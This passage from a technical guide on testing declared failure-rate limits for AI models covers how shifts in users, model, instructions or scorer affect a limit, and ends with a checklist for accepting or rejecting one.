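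All these formulas assume independent outputs. If several outputs come from one prompt, the operator can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling prompts, keeping all of each prompt's outputs together, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does with whole papers.

### After a change of users, model or scorer

A test sample supports a claim only about the kind of prompts it came from. Suppose the failure rate is 0.05% on ordinary prompts and 10% on attacks. A sample of ordinary prompts would support a limit of 0.1%. If attackers later send 1% of all prompts, the overall rate rises to 0.15% and exceeds the limit, although the model hasn't changed. The failure rate on a fixed list of attacks depends on who compiled the list. It is clearer to declare separate limits for ordinary use and for attacks, and to test the attack limit with an adversary who can adapt, as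 in the MANCELLE experiments.

When the users change, the operator needs a new sample of prompts and new human labels, since the judge may also make different mistakes on unfamiliar subjects. The operator also needs to refit any calibrated threshold or penalty weight, as the failures on NQ-Open and PopQA show.

A new model requires new outputs and a new check of the judge. Reusing the old values of s and f assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' text. Changing the instructions can matter as much as further training. Moon trained one model to abstain, and it answered 1% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered at least 93%.

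Replacing the scorer changes what the limit means. In Han's experiments, a fixed penalty weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful help with Jev and 9.7% with the open scorer. After a replacement, the operator has to correct the new scorer's average, repeat any training or calibration that used the old scorer, and measure the result again with an independent scorer.

### Checklist for a declared limit

1. The declaration states the harm or error, the maximum, and whether it applies to the expected rate, to every prompt or to every output.
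2. A second limit covers needless refusals or unanswered questions.
3. The test prompts are a fresh random sample from the intended use, with attacks tested separately.
4. The operator fixed the number of outputs, the allowed failures and the number of model versions before the test.
5. People have measured how much harm the judge misses, using examples found without it. For a limit below the judge's false-alarm rate, they have also checked every flagged output.
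6. Accept the limit if the 95% upper bound, including the judge's errors, is below it. A measured rate below the limit is not enough.
7. Reject the limit if the 95% lower bound is above it, or if any confirmed output breaks a limit that applies to every output. If the interval includes the limit, collect more outputs or leave the limit undeclared.
8. Repeat the test after a change of model, instructions, scorer or users.
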